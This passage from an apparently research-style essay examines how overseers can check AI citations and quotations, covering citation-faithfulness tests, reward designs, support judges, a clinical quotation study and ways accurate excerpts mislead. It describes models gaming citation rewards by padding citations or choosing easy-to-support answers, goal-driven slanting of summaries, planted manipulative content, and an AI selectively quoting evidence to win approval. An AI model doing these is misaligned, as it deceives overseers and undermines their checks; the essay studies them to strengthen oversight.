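The citation followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the prompt was identical to the original and the model gave its original citation, so the planted words caused these changes.

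Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model that cites the cartoon summary once the words are in it may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check individual cases to see which reading fits. The test also can't show that the other citations were faithful, since a model may keep citing a passage that played no part in its answer. And the test covers citations of whole passages rather than quotations, which would have shown the reader how little the cartoon summary had to offer.

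A more direct test is to remove the cited text and see whether the model would still give the same answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used this to improve LongCite's citations. They score each citation as follows:

reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | source without the cited sentences)

Suppose a model gives the statement "The pump failed its heat test twice" a probability of 0.5 when its input is only the cited sentence, and 0.01 when its input is the rest of the source. The reward is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9 with natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.5 in both cases, the reward is zero, because the cited sentence wasn't needed. A good citation can also score near zero if the source states the same fact twice, since the other copy is still in the input when the cited sentence is removed.

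Using this reward to choose the best of up to ten candidate citations, then training the model on the results, raised LongCite's average score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. GPT-4o judges how fully the cited sentences support each statement and how many of them are relevant, and the score combines the two. So citations that the model depends on more also tend to score higher, although a high score doesn't prove that the model used them.

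### What a reward for quoting can teach instead

A model trained on a reward learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted. GopherCite's training penalized the obvious shortcuts, such as leaving the quotation empty, making it very short or naming a page that wasn't in the prompt, but other shortcuts are harder to block.

The citations that scored best under SelfCite's reward tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so a model trained to prefer them could learn to cite more sentences instead of better ones. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations, so that both citations in each comparison were about the same length. Without this step, the average citation grew from 105.7 to 152.9 tokens, which would give an overseer more to read. On one set of questions, the share of cited text that was relevant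 fell from 82.3% to 62.9%.

Quote-Tuning could have a similar problem. Its score doesn't distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, so a model could raise its score by stringing together stock phrases from Wikipedia. The training also made Llama 2's answers on TruthfulQA slightly less informative, though more truthful. Zhang, Marone and colleagues think the model became more cautious and more likely to decline to answer.

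A model can also learn to give answers that are easy to support, like the one about strawberries. GopherCite's raters had to judge plausibility separately to catch this, and the reward model's scores didn't always match their judgments. After reinforcement learning, when GopherCite wrote more candidate answers to each explanatory question, the one with the highest reward was plausible less often. The reward model was also given only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so it couldn't penalise a quotation that left out contrary evidence.

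Rewarding correct answers alone doesn't seem to improve citations either. Khan and Bhuyan ran their test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited detectably better than the original model, and one was three percentage points worse on the web-page questions. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. However, it gave the agents fixed passages, and they had been trained to search for their own.

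Khan and Bhuyan propose adding planted words during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows them. They haven't trained a model this way. If developers always put the words at the end of a passage, as in the test, a model might learn only to ignore the ends of passages.

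## Deciding whether a quotation supports the claim

After a program finds a quotation in the source, someone still has to decide whether the quotation establishes the claim. Most current models choose quotations that don't support their claims far more often than they misquote. In the clinical tests by Zhang and colleagues, eleven of the fourteen models attached exact quotations to over 90% of their claims, but even the best model fully supported only 78.3% of its claims.

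### The "according to" test

Rashkin and colleagues call a claim s attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". If a test report records that a pump failed its heat test twice but gives no cause, a listener would agree with "According to the test report, the pump failed its heat test twice" but not with "According to the test report, the pump failed its heat test because a seal leaked", even if a seal did leak.

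The claim must make sense by itself before anyone can test it. The "it" in "It failed twice" could refer to anything, so the judge first uses the conversation to rewrite the claim as a sentence that can be understood alone, such as "The pump failed its heat test twice". The date matters too, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

Annotators in the study worked in two steps. They first read a model's statement without the source and said whether they understood it, because readers who see the source too early tend to fill in whatever a vague statement leaves out. They then saw the source and applied the test. They also had instructions to reject a statement that changed even a slight detail or left out important context.

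The definition requires the listener to agree "with a chosen level of confidence" but does not specify the level. Much of the disagreement between judges comes from choosing different levels.

### Citation recall and precision

An answer usually makes several claims, each with its own citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, score such answers in two ways:

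citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need support

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their claim. P is the number that support only part of their claim, in cases where no single citation supports the whole claim but the claim's citations together do.

Suppose a system makes three claims about the pump and attaches five quotations:

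| Claim | Quotations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The pump passed its pressure test but failed its heat test twice | (a) "The pump passed its pressure test"; (b) "It failed its heat test twice" | Each supports half of the claim, and together they support all of it |
| The pump passed a heat test after a repair | (c) "After a repair it passed the heat test once"; (d) "The pump passed its pressure test" | (c) supports the claim fully, (d) not at all |
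| The committee rejected the pump because of its heat failures | (e) "The committee did not find the pump safe for continuous use" | Partial, because the report doesn't give the committee's reason |

Two of the three claims have full support, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Quotation (c) counts towards F, and (a) and (b) count towards P, so precision is (1 + 2)/5, or 60%. Quotation (e) is relevant but adds nothing to the numerator, because its claim still lacks full support.

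Low recall is a more serious problem for an overseer than low precision, because it leaves claims unproved, while low precision mostly wastes reading time. Neither score penalises length, so a system that quoted the entire pump report after each of the first two claims would get full marks on both scores. An overseer who wants quick checks therefore also needs a limit on quotation length.

A system can also score well by copying text that doesn't answer the question. When someone asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied accurate statements about biological evolution. Across the four search engines Liu and colleagues tested, those with higher citation precision got lower usefulness ratings (correlation −0.96). Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the Bing Chat example is another reason to score usefulness separately,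 as GopherCite's raters did with plausibility.

### People, entailment models and language models as judges

People can apply the "according to" test directly, but they make mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with language models on 45 sets of answers to 36 topics. The human judges sometimes missed a sentence that stated the claim outright when it came in the middle or at the end of a passage. They occasionally marked a claim as fully supported when the passage did not support it at all, perhaps because they already knew the topic.

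An entailment model is a language model trained only to decide whether one text establishes another. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used one called TRUE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. TRUE reads all the passages cited for a sentence and returns 1 if they establish the sentence and 0 if they don't. To test a single citation, their program runs TRUE on that citation alone and then on the others. Quotation (d) above would fail, because it can't support the claim by itself and (c) can. TRUE can't return "partly supported", which makes its precision scores lower than people's.

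A general language model can follow more detailed instructions. The judge in the clinical tests, deepseek-v4-flash, chose among full support, partial support, no support and contradiction, and the researchers took the majority of three verdicts. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three language models with two human annotators on claims from search systems that handle more than text.

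Percentages of agreement can mislead when most citations are good. Two judges who each accept 90% of citations at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges agree 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

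| Study | Judges compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Pairs of trained annotators | 88–92% | Not given |
| Liu and colleagues | Pairs of online workers | Over 82% | Not given |
| Gao and colleagues | Entailment model and people, recall | 85.1% | 0.70 |
| Gao and colleagues | Entailment model and people, precision | 77.6% | 0.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two of the researchers | 91.4% | 0.85 |
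| Zhang and colleagues | Language model and each researcher | 91.4% and 88.6% | 0.86 and 0.81 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Three language models and each annotator | 80.4–90.2% and 90.1–95.0% | Not given |

The studies used different material, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. But it suggests that a good language model agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. The disagreements are mostly about partial support, as they were in the TREC comparison. In the multimodal audit, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about slight overstatements.

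The judge model in the clinical tests was strict too. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of its cases without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, and whenever they disagreed with it, it had rated the claim as less well supported than they had. The study's support rates may therefore be somewhat low.

A judge's scores become less trustworthy when a system uses them to select its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that the entailment model scored highest for recall. On one set of questions, this raised recall by 8.6 points when the entailment model did the scoring, but by only 4.6 points when people did. On another set, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. An overseer who trains a model on a judge's scores should expect a similar gap and have people check some of the results.

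### The clinical study, step by step

Zhang and colleagues took 74 subsections from four American guidelines on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection, a language model wrote one question asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the subject with a patient, for a total of 222. Another model retrieved the relevant guideline sections once, so all fourteen models answered from the same text. Zhang and colleagues prompted them to answer in two or three short sentences, with an exact quotation after each claim.

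A program split each answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a clinical claim. The program then checked whether a quotation followed each claim and whether the quotation's words were in the cited section. For each quotation that passed, the judge decided how much of the claim it supported. The table shows how many of each model's claims were left after each step, for seven of the fourteen models.

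| Model | Has a quotation | Quotation is exact | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
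| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Many of the weakest models' claims failed before the last step, in which a judge checks whether the quotation supports the claim. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, and only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations were exact. Very few of Claude Opus 5's claims failed before the last step, but about 60% failed there because the judge did not find them fully supported. Of its 658 claims, 645 had an exact quotation. The judge found 244 of these fully supported, 399 partly supported and two not supported at all.

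The figures vary between runs and judges. When the researchers repeated the test twice, Opus 5 fully supported 43.4% and 43.2% of its claims, averaging 41.2% over all three runs. They also had GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 judge the answers from the first run. Grok gave the lowest scores, but GPT-5-mini's answers scored at least 36 percentage points higher than Opus 5's under every judge.

One of the partly supported claims from Opus 5 was that a pregnant patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation recommends counselling about the benefits of aspirin and gives the dose and purpose, but not when to start. A clinician who reads only the quotation can confirm most of the advice, but has to open the guideline to check the 12-week start.

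The judge sorted such failures into four kinds. The examples here are invented:

| Shortfall | Quotation | Claim | Cases for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "It failed its heat test twice" | It failed its heat test twice because a seal leaked | 347 |
| Strength inflation | "Operators may consider a second test" | Operators must run a second test | 40 |
| Scope inflation | "Pumps over ten years old need a yearly test" | All pumps need a yearly test | 9 |
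| Causal upgrade | "Failures are more common in pumps that run overnight" | Running a pump overnight causes failures | 5 |

Unsupported additions were the most common kind for every model. They are less worrying than the other three kinds, because the missing detail may be elsewhere in the source. In the other three, the claim goes further than the source's statement on the same point.

Long claims are harder to support fully because they can fail on a single missing detail. Over half of Opus 5's claims with exact quotations had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. The judge found full support for 28.1% of Opus 5's long claims and 59.3% of its claims under 25 words, compared with 72.1% and 81.0% for GPT-5.4. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate for claims with exact quotations would have risen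 from 37.8% to about 45%. GPT-5.4's rate was 76.9%, so length explains only a small part of the gap.

The prompt also explains some of it. The researchers had asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", and a model that follows that instruction may leave out a necessary detail. They then tried asking for a passage that supported every point in the claim. Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, though its true gain is probably closer to 13 points than 17, because it averaged 41.2% over three runs with the original prompt. GPT-5-mini rose from 78.3% to 88.6%, but GPT-4.1-mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3%. Quotations became 27% longer overall, which seems acceptable.

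Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had already read. For each claim with an unsupported addition, the researchers gave deepseek-v4-flash those sections and asked it to copy passages that supported the whole claim, and a program checked the copied words. This recovered 316 of 345 such claims from Opus 5, which brought its total to 85.1%. GPT-5-mini reached 92.8%. These totals may be too high, because the same model that had judged support also decided whether the new passages were sufficient, and the human check didn't cover them. Still, a second search for better quotations looks like an easy improvement, and it gives the overseer a list of claims for which the search found nothing.

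### Why other studies report different rates

The 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues was an early measurement of the same problem. They paid 34 people to judge answers by Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat to 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, with a range from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai. On average, 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

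The search engines of 2023 cited whole web pages, and the judges could look for support anywhere on the page. The clinical judge saw only quotations, which averaged 176 characters for Claude Opus 5. The results therefore don't show that the search engines supported their claims better than Opus 5. The 85.1% that Opus 5 reached after a search of whole sections is the closer comparison, although the questions and judges still differ.

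Some recent figures look much better. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that write cited summaries of scientific papers, running each with four open models. Five automated judges checked whether the cited passages supported the text. For the same outputs, the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge.

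The judges differ mainly in strictness. Goo and colleagues tested them on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled. The most lenient judge, AttrScore, accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest, an entailment model based on DeBERTa, caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones, so many of the additional claims it rejected were false alarms.

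The judges also flagged different citations. AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o mostly agreed on which of 300 citations from the two systems were supported. But when one judge flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. An overseer who changes judges would therefore send people a largely different list to review.

Goo and colleagues propose to set the judge's threshold using citations that people have labelled as unsupported. A program sorts n such citations by the judge's score, from lowest to highest, and uses the score in position k as the threshold:

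k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the share of unsupported citations that the overseer is willing to miss. With 99 labelled citations and α = 10%, k is 90, so the program flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions among them, so the program has at least a 90% chance of catching it.

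The guarantee depends on that condition. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using irrelevant passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. The program then caught only 37% of claims whose cited passages discussed the right topic but contradicted the claim. To catch 90% of these harder cases, it would have to flag about 46% of all the citations the systems produced. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes a similar weakness in fact-checking tests. Some of their unsupported examples come with no real evidence, while harder ones share names and wording with the claim and lack only the decisive fact. A judge that reliably rejects the first kind may still accept the second, which a model would produce if it had learned to satisfy the judge.

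### Negative, statistical and multi-step claims

Some claims need more than a better quotation. For example, "The pump failed two of its three heat tests" involves a calculation, more than one step and an unstated negative. The system can quote the sentence about the two failures and the one about the later pass, and the overseer can add them up. But the overseer also needs to know that there were no other heat tests, which neither sentence establishes.

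A negative claim is easy to support with a quotation when the source states it, as in the report's statement that the committee did not find the pump safe, but hard when the source doesn't mention the subject. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks what language models write in encyclopedia articles, requires its judge to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention something. Otherwise, the judge would count gaps in the evidence as errors by the model.

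*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) allows a "no" only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. Suppose the pump report also included the sentence "This report lists every heat test up to June". The overseer could then accept that the pump had no other heat test up to June, but would learn nothing about July. A system that makes a negative claim should therefore quote the statement of completeness and show the whole list it covers.

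Without such a statement, the system can describe a search that someone else can repeat. It should name the documents, the search terms and the number of matches, and claim only what the search can show. A program can check the claim "A search of these 300 reports for 'heat test' found no others", but that search doesn't establish that there were no others, because another test might be recorded as a "thermal trial".

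For a small calculation, the system can quote each number and show the sum. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the *Lord of the Rings* films, which run 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can check that these add up to 558 minutes, but must also know that the three films make up the trilogy and that all three times are for the cinema versions. A careful system would quote sources for those facts too.

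To check a larger count, such as how many Wikipedia articles contain a certain word, the overseer needs a saved dataset and a program they can rerun on it. If the count requires judgement, such as how many of 300 reports describe a serious fault, the system can supply a table with its verdict on each report. The overseer then checks a random sample and, as with the conference schedule, can calculate in advance how likely the sample is to reveal an error. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, 59 checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time. The system can support a "yes" with a quotation, but the overseer has to read the whole report to check a "no".

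Data that changes quickly adds another difficulty. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) contains 198 questions that people had asked an AI analyst about cryptocurrency, such as which tokens of a certain size had risen more than 10% in a day. Answering one question can take 10 to 20 calls to price feeds, search engines and other tools. No single passage contains the answer, and running the same query the next day may give a different answer. The system would need to save each tool's output with the time and the calculation, so the overseer can repeat the work on the same data. When sources disagree, the overseer would also have to check that the system used the right one.

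For longer chains of reasoning, an overseer can separate what the source states from what the model infers. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, do this with answers about videos. They set aside sentences that only draw a conclusion, then split the rest into single facts and check each one against the cited moment in the video or soundtrack. Splitting helps because a citation may support only part of a sentence.

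Models can reach the right answer and still cite badly. On a small sample of ten questions from one set of educational videos, Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.0% for accuracy. But it gave citations for only 59.7% of the sentences that needed them, and those citations scored 24.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Wan and colleagues also tried programs that handle reasoning and citation separately. These raised the overall citation score by 9.6 points on average, but often made the answers to complex questions less accurate.

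Their score leaves out the conclusions because nothing in the video states them. A model could therefore cite every fact perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A program can redo this last step if it is arithmetic, but if it is a judgement, such as whether two failures and one pass make a pump unsafe, the overseer has to weigh it as an argument.

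## How an accurate quotation can mislead

An overseer may confirm that a quotation is in the source and seems to support the claim, yet still form a false belief, often because the words meant something different in their original context. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* calls such a quotation a contextomy, and notes that the shorter a passage is, the more its meaning depends on the surrounding text. Readers may not account for the missing context. *Quote … Unquote* (2006), a conference paper on quotation in argument, observes that quotation marks signal an exact copy, and cites research suggesting they also imply that the quotation faithfully conveys what the speaker meant.

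### Eight kinds of misleading excerpt

The table gives an invented example of each kind. A program would find the quoted words in every case, although it would have to allow ellipses to accept the second.

| Kind | What is in the source | What the system quotes | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut negation or condition | "The pump is safe if an operator checks it every hour" | "The pump is safe" | The rest of the sentence |
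| Elision | "The pump passed the heat test but failed the pressure test" | "The pump passed … the pressure test" | The missing words |
| Rejected view | "The repair appears to have solved the problem. Later tests show that it did not" | "The repair appears to have solved the problem" | The next sentence, or a later chapter |
| Question or hypothetical | "Suppose the pump is safe. It would still be too loud" | "the pump is safe" | The start of the sentence |
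| Lost speaker or date | "The manufacturer told us in 2019: 'The pump has never failed a test'" | "The pump has never failed a test" | The words just before it, or the title page |
| Satire or fiction | A joke in a staff newsletter: "The committee tests each pump by shouting at it" | The same sentence | The rest of the newsletter, or knowing what kind of publication it is |
| One favourable passage | Two failed heat tests on page 3 of a report and a pass on page 40 | "It passed the heat test" | The whole document |
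| One favourable document | One report of a pass and nine reports of failures | "It passed the heat test" | The other documents |

The amount of surrounding text an overseer needs can vary a lot within one kind of misleading quotation. In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin admitted that it seemed "absurd in the highest possible degree" to suppose that natural selection had formed the eye. Wikipedia (2008) prints the continuation, which begins "Yet reason tells me" and concludes that the difficulty "can hardly be considered real". In this case, a few more lines are enough to show Darwin's view. But an author may also spend a whole chapter setting out a theory before rejecting it. A paragraph of context would then only make the misleading quotation more convincing.

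Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* describes a similar case. Benjamin Bradlee, who edited *The Washington Post*, did say "To hell with the news", but the start of the same sentence shows that he was giving an example of an attitude that would get journalists into trouble.

Checking a quotation against its source may not reveal that the source is out of date. A system might quote a 2019 medical guideline accurately and give the right year, but the overseer would still need a second document to learn that a newer guideline had replaced it.

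World Wide Words' *Contextomy* describes publishers and theatre managers as notorious for lifting a few words of praise from reviews for advertisements. It expected European rules on unfair commercial practices, which became British law in May 2008, to outlaw this. A reader can find out whether the critic liked the play by reading the whole review, but has to read other reviews to find out whether other critics agreed.

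### True quotations and false answers

Some quotations mislead without losing any context. GopherCite's "wings" answer about Red Bull was misleading even though the quotation itself included the word "slogan".

Menick and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to measure how often accurate quotations mislead. People rated 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported when they saw them with their quotations, but only 22.2% of the same answers truthful and informative when they saw them without quotations, next to a list of correct and incorrect answers. At least 37% of the answers therefore passed the first test and failed the second. Gopher, the underlying model, scored 21.2% on the second test without quoting anything, so quotation barely changed how often answers were truthful and informative.

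The format makes these errors more likely when the truth is too obvious for anyone to have written down, as with Red Bull. By contrast, when the researchers asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because there are articles debunking the myth that people use only 10%.

More surrounding text would not have helped with the Red Bull answer. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true, but their training examples had not covered slogans or fiction. Clearer instructions might have helped. Menick and colleagues also suggest letting a model argue from common sense when it has no source. An overseer could then see that the answer rests on an argument and check that argument.

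### How models mislead with true material

A model can slant true information without being told to deceive. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested twelve models on 160 invented decisions, such as whether a family should join a health plan. Each decision came with six facts, three in favour and three against. In one version, the model only had to write a short summary to help with the decision. In the other, it had a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme aimed to enrol more families.

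The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts without a goal and 98.5% with one. But with a goal, 11 of the 12 models were significantly more likely to put favourable facts first, and all 12 used more favourable wording. For example, a plan's maximum annual cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most care outside its network became an "emergency safety net".

Two people then compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal. In 56% of judgements on the 25 pairs with the largest measured slant, they picked the summary written with a goal as the one that gave a better impression than the facts warranted. For the 25 pairs with the smallest slant, they did so in 14% of judgements.

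Exact quotation would prevent a model from adding "just" inside the quotation marks, but not in the sentence that introduces them. It also wouldn't affect the order. The low rate of omission offers limited reassurance, because a model summarising six facts has room for all of them. A model that quotes two sentences from a 50-page report has to leave out almost everything.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate deception. They used GPT-4.1-mini to build social media feeds meant to lead other models to believe a rumour, without any post presenting it as established. One copy gathered true material about a news event, another arranged it into posts, and a third checked the posts against the records and asked for revisions. A model then read the feed and decided whether it supported the rumour.

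Twelve of the fourteen models tested accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. One feed, about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene early on and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had established. Careful selection and arrangement made a large difference. For rumours about that attack, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a single model wrote the feed from one prompt.

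The experiment used newly written posts, so it doesn't measure the effect of verbatim excerpts. But a system could quote two accurate sentences about Merabet's arrival and death in the same order, which could lead readers to make the same mistake.

Someone can also plant a document for a model to find and quote. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a method in which one model writes three social media comments that imply a false claim without directly supporting it. A second model assesses whether the comments seem authentic, and a third uses that assessment to make them more credible. If an AI system later quotes one of these comments, the string search will succeed because the comment is on the page. Reading the surrounding text won't reveal the deception if the same person wrote that too. The overseer needs to know who wrote the page, or find an independent source.

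### Whether a correction removes the impression

If an overseer accepts a misleading excerpt, reading the full passage a week later may not undo all the damage. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, report that people readily change their minds immediately after a correction, but that the change rarely lasts. As their title indicates, people who forget the correction tend to return to the false belief.

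Another possible reason is that readers infer more than the text states. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and half then read a correction. The researchers asked what participants believed about the character and likely behaviour of the person in the article. They propose that such wider judgements help to explain why misinformation persists. Someone who learns that there was no fraud might still think the accused is dishonest. In some other experiments, however, people fully discounted a retracted statement about a person's behaviour.

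In these experiments, the corrected statements were false. A misleading quotation may be harder to correct, because the speaker did say the words and nobody can withdraw them. The correction has to explain what the speaker meant, which gives readers more to remember. It therefore seems safer to show the context with the quotation than to send it afterwards.

AI judges may have a related problem. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and then on truthful corrections. After the corrections, the models answered factual questions correctly again, but their decisions that depended on those facts did not recover. A judge that reads a correction in its prompt, rather than learning it in training, may behave differently. Still, checking that a judge now has the fact right doesn't show that its earlier verdict has changed. It would be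 better to use a new judge that has never seen the excerpt.

### Detecting altered meanings and missing facts

Researchers have also tried to detect misleading quotations automatically. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) collected 1,600 Korean news articles whose headlines quoted someone inexactly. Trained annotators judged that 814 of the headlines changed the speaker's meaning. In one case, a financial expert had warned that the country might end up like Greece if it did not protect its finances, but the headline dropped the condition and said that a Greek-style debt crisis was approaching.

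Their program compares the quotation in the headline with the most similar one in the article. It achieved an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 would mean it found every misleading headline with no false alarms. The researchers had left out headlines whose quotations exactly matched the article, reasoning that string matching could deal with them. A strict string search would reject all 1,600 remaining quotations, so the program could help to sort the harmful alterations from the harmless ones. But its score doesn't measure how well it detects exact quotations that mislead.

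Detecting omissions requires a different approach because there is no suspicious wording to examine. In *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024) look for important facts that other outlets reported about an event but the article under review left out. Ten annotators read a neutral report on each of 82 controversial events, then judged how important other statements about the event were. The researchers used these judgements to train models to recognise important statements.

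A model that saw only the statement was right 61.9% of the time, no better than the roughly 64% it would get by calling everything in the dataset important. Adding 100 words from a Reuters report on the same event raised its accuracy to 84.6%. The best model, which read 500 words, reached 89.7%. A summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article worked about as well as a neutral report, which is useful when no neutral source exists.

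After recognising important statements, the program must work out which articles omit them. Jaradat and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 2,453 events and compared the number of omissions it found for each outlet with published ratings of the outlet's bias. The correlations were only 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. A strong correlation was unlikely because the ratings also cover other kinds of bias, but the result leaves it unclear how well the full procedure works.

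A strong effect on the reader is a poor sign that a passage is misleading, because good evidence changes people's minds too. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this signal by measuring how unevenly the posts in a feed shifted a model's belief when it read them one at a time. They set a threshold for raising an alarm using feeds of short, plain fragments. This flagged many misleading feeds, but also 81% to 100% of the feeds that properly established their claims.

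### Showing more of the source

The simplest remedy is to show the overseer more of the text around the quotation. A program that has located the quotation can do this with little extra computation. The program should follow a fixed rule for how much to show, because a system that selected a misleading sentence could also select a misleading paragraph.

The program should at least extend every quotation to the full sentence. This adds only a few words, and it reveals most negations and conditions that were cut, as well as any words left out within the sentence. Adding the sentences on either side reveals many cases where the quoted view is hypothetical or one the speaker rejects. The program can also show the speaker, the date, the section heading and the type of publication when it has them.

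Checking that a quotation has kept its original meaning matters most when the quotation is exact. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) point out in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* that this is all a reader has to check in an exact quotation, whereas a reader checking a paraphrase must also compare the wording.

Reading the text around each quotation takes more time. The quotations in Worledge and colleagues' test answers averaged 14.5 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute could read ten of them in about 35 seconds. With 100 words on either side of each quotation, they would take almost nine minutes. If each came from a different 5,000-word document, reading all ten documents would take more than three hours, which defeats the purpose of quoting. An overseer could save time by reading the full sentences that contain each quotation, and longer passages only for a random few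 or for those on which the decision depends.

A 100-word window around a quotation won't reveal a contrary passage 37 pages away. A second model could search the rest of the document for passages that weaken the claim, and a program could check that the passages it quotes appear there. But the document itself may be the only one of ten that supports the claim. The overseer then needs evidence from other sources, and Jaradat and colleagues' results suggest that even a short extract from an independent report can show what is missing.

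Showing more of the source also fails when the reader draws the false inference. Hu and colleagues gave a judge model the complete feed and reports from five models that had already read it. The judge still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A majority vote among the five did no better, accepting 59.6% to 75.0%. No post contradicted the rumour, and the five reports may have made the unsupported conclusion look well established.

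It did help to ask whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. Hu and colleagues had a model label each post, and a program flagged any feed that strongly promoted a claim no single post established. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. Four models given this assessment became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate in deciding which claims to accept.

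An overseer could apply the same test to quotations by asking which one establishes the claim on its own. The test is too strict for claims that need several pieces of evidence, such as a claim about the combined length of three films. When Hu and colleagues built feeds in the same way for claims that were not rumours, only 38.8% of the feeds contained a post that established the claim. Many of the others would probably fail the test too, so an overseer should treat a failure as a reason to ask for the missing step, not as proof that the claim is false.

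## What can be inferred from evidence chosen by an interested party

An AI system that must quote can leave passages out, but it can't make them up. Economists have studied people in the same position, such as a seller who may keep quiet about a product's faults but can't lie about them. They use the term "hard evidence" for the facts such a person can show. Their models help an overseer decide how much weight to give a quotation when the system chooses the quotations and wants a particular answer accepted.

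### Three passes out of ten

Suppose a report lists ten tests of a new pump, each marked pass or fail. A safe pump passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe pump with probability 0.6, regardless of the other results. The overseer hasn't read the report and initially thinks the pump is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

If a program picks three results at random and all three are passes, the overseer can compare how likely that is for each kind of pump:

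P(three passes | safe) / P(three passes | unsafe) = 0.9³ / 0.6³ ≈ 3.4

The odds are now 3.4 to 1 that the pump is safe, which is a probability of 77%.

Now suppose an AI system that wants the pump approved picks the three results, and shows three passes whenever the report contains them. The overseer learns only that the report has at least three passes. That is true for almost every safe pump, but also for 98.8% of unsafe ones:

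P(at least three passes | safe) / P(at least three passes | unsafe) ≈ 1.000 / 0.988 ≈ 1.01

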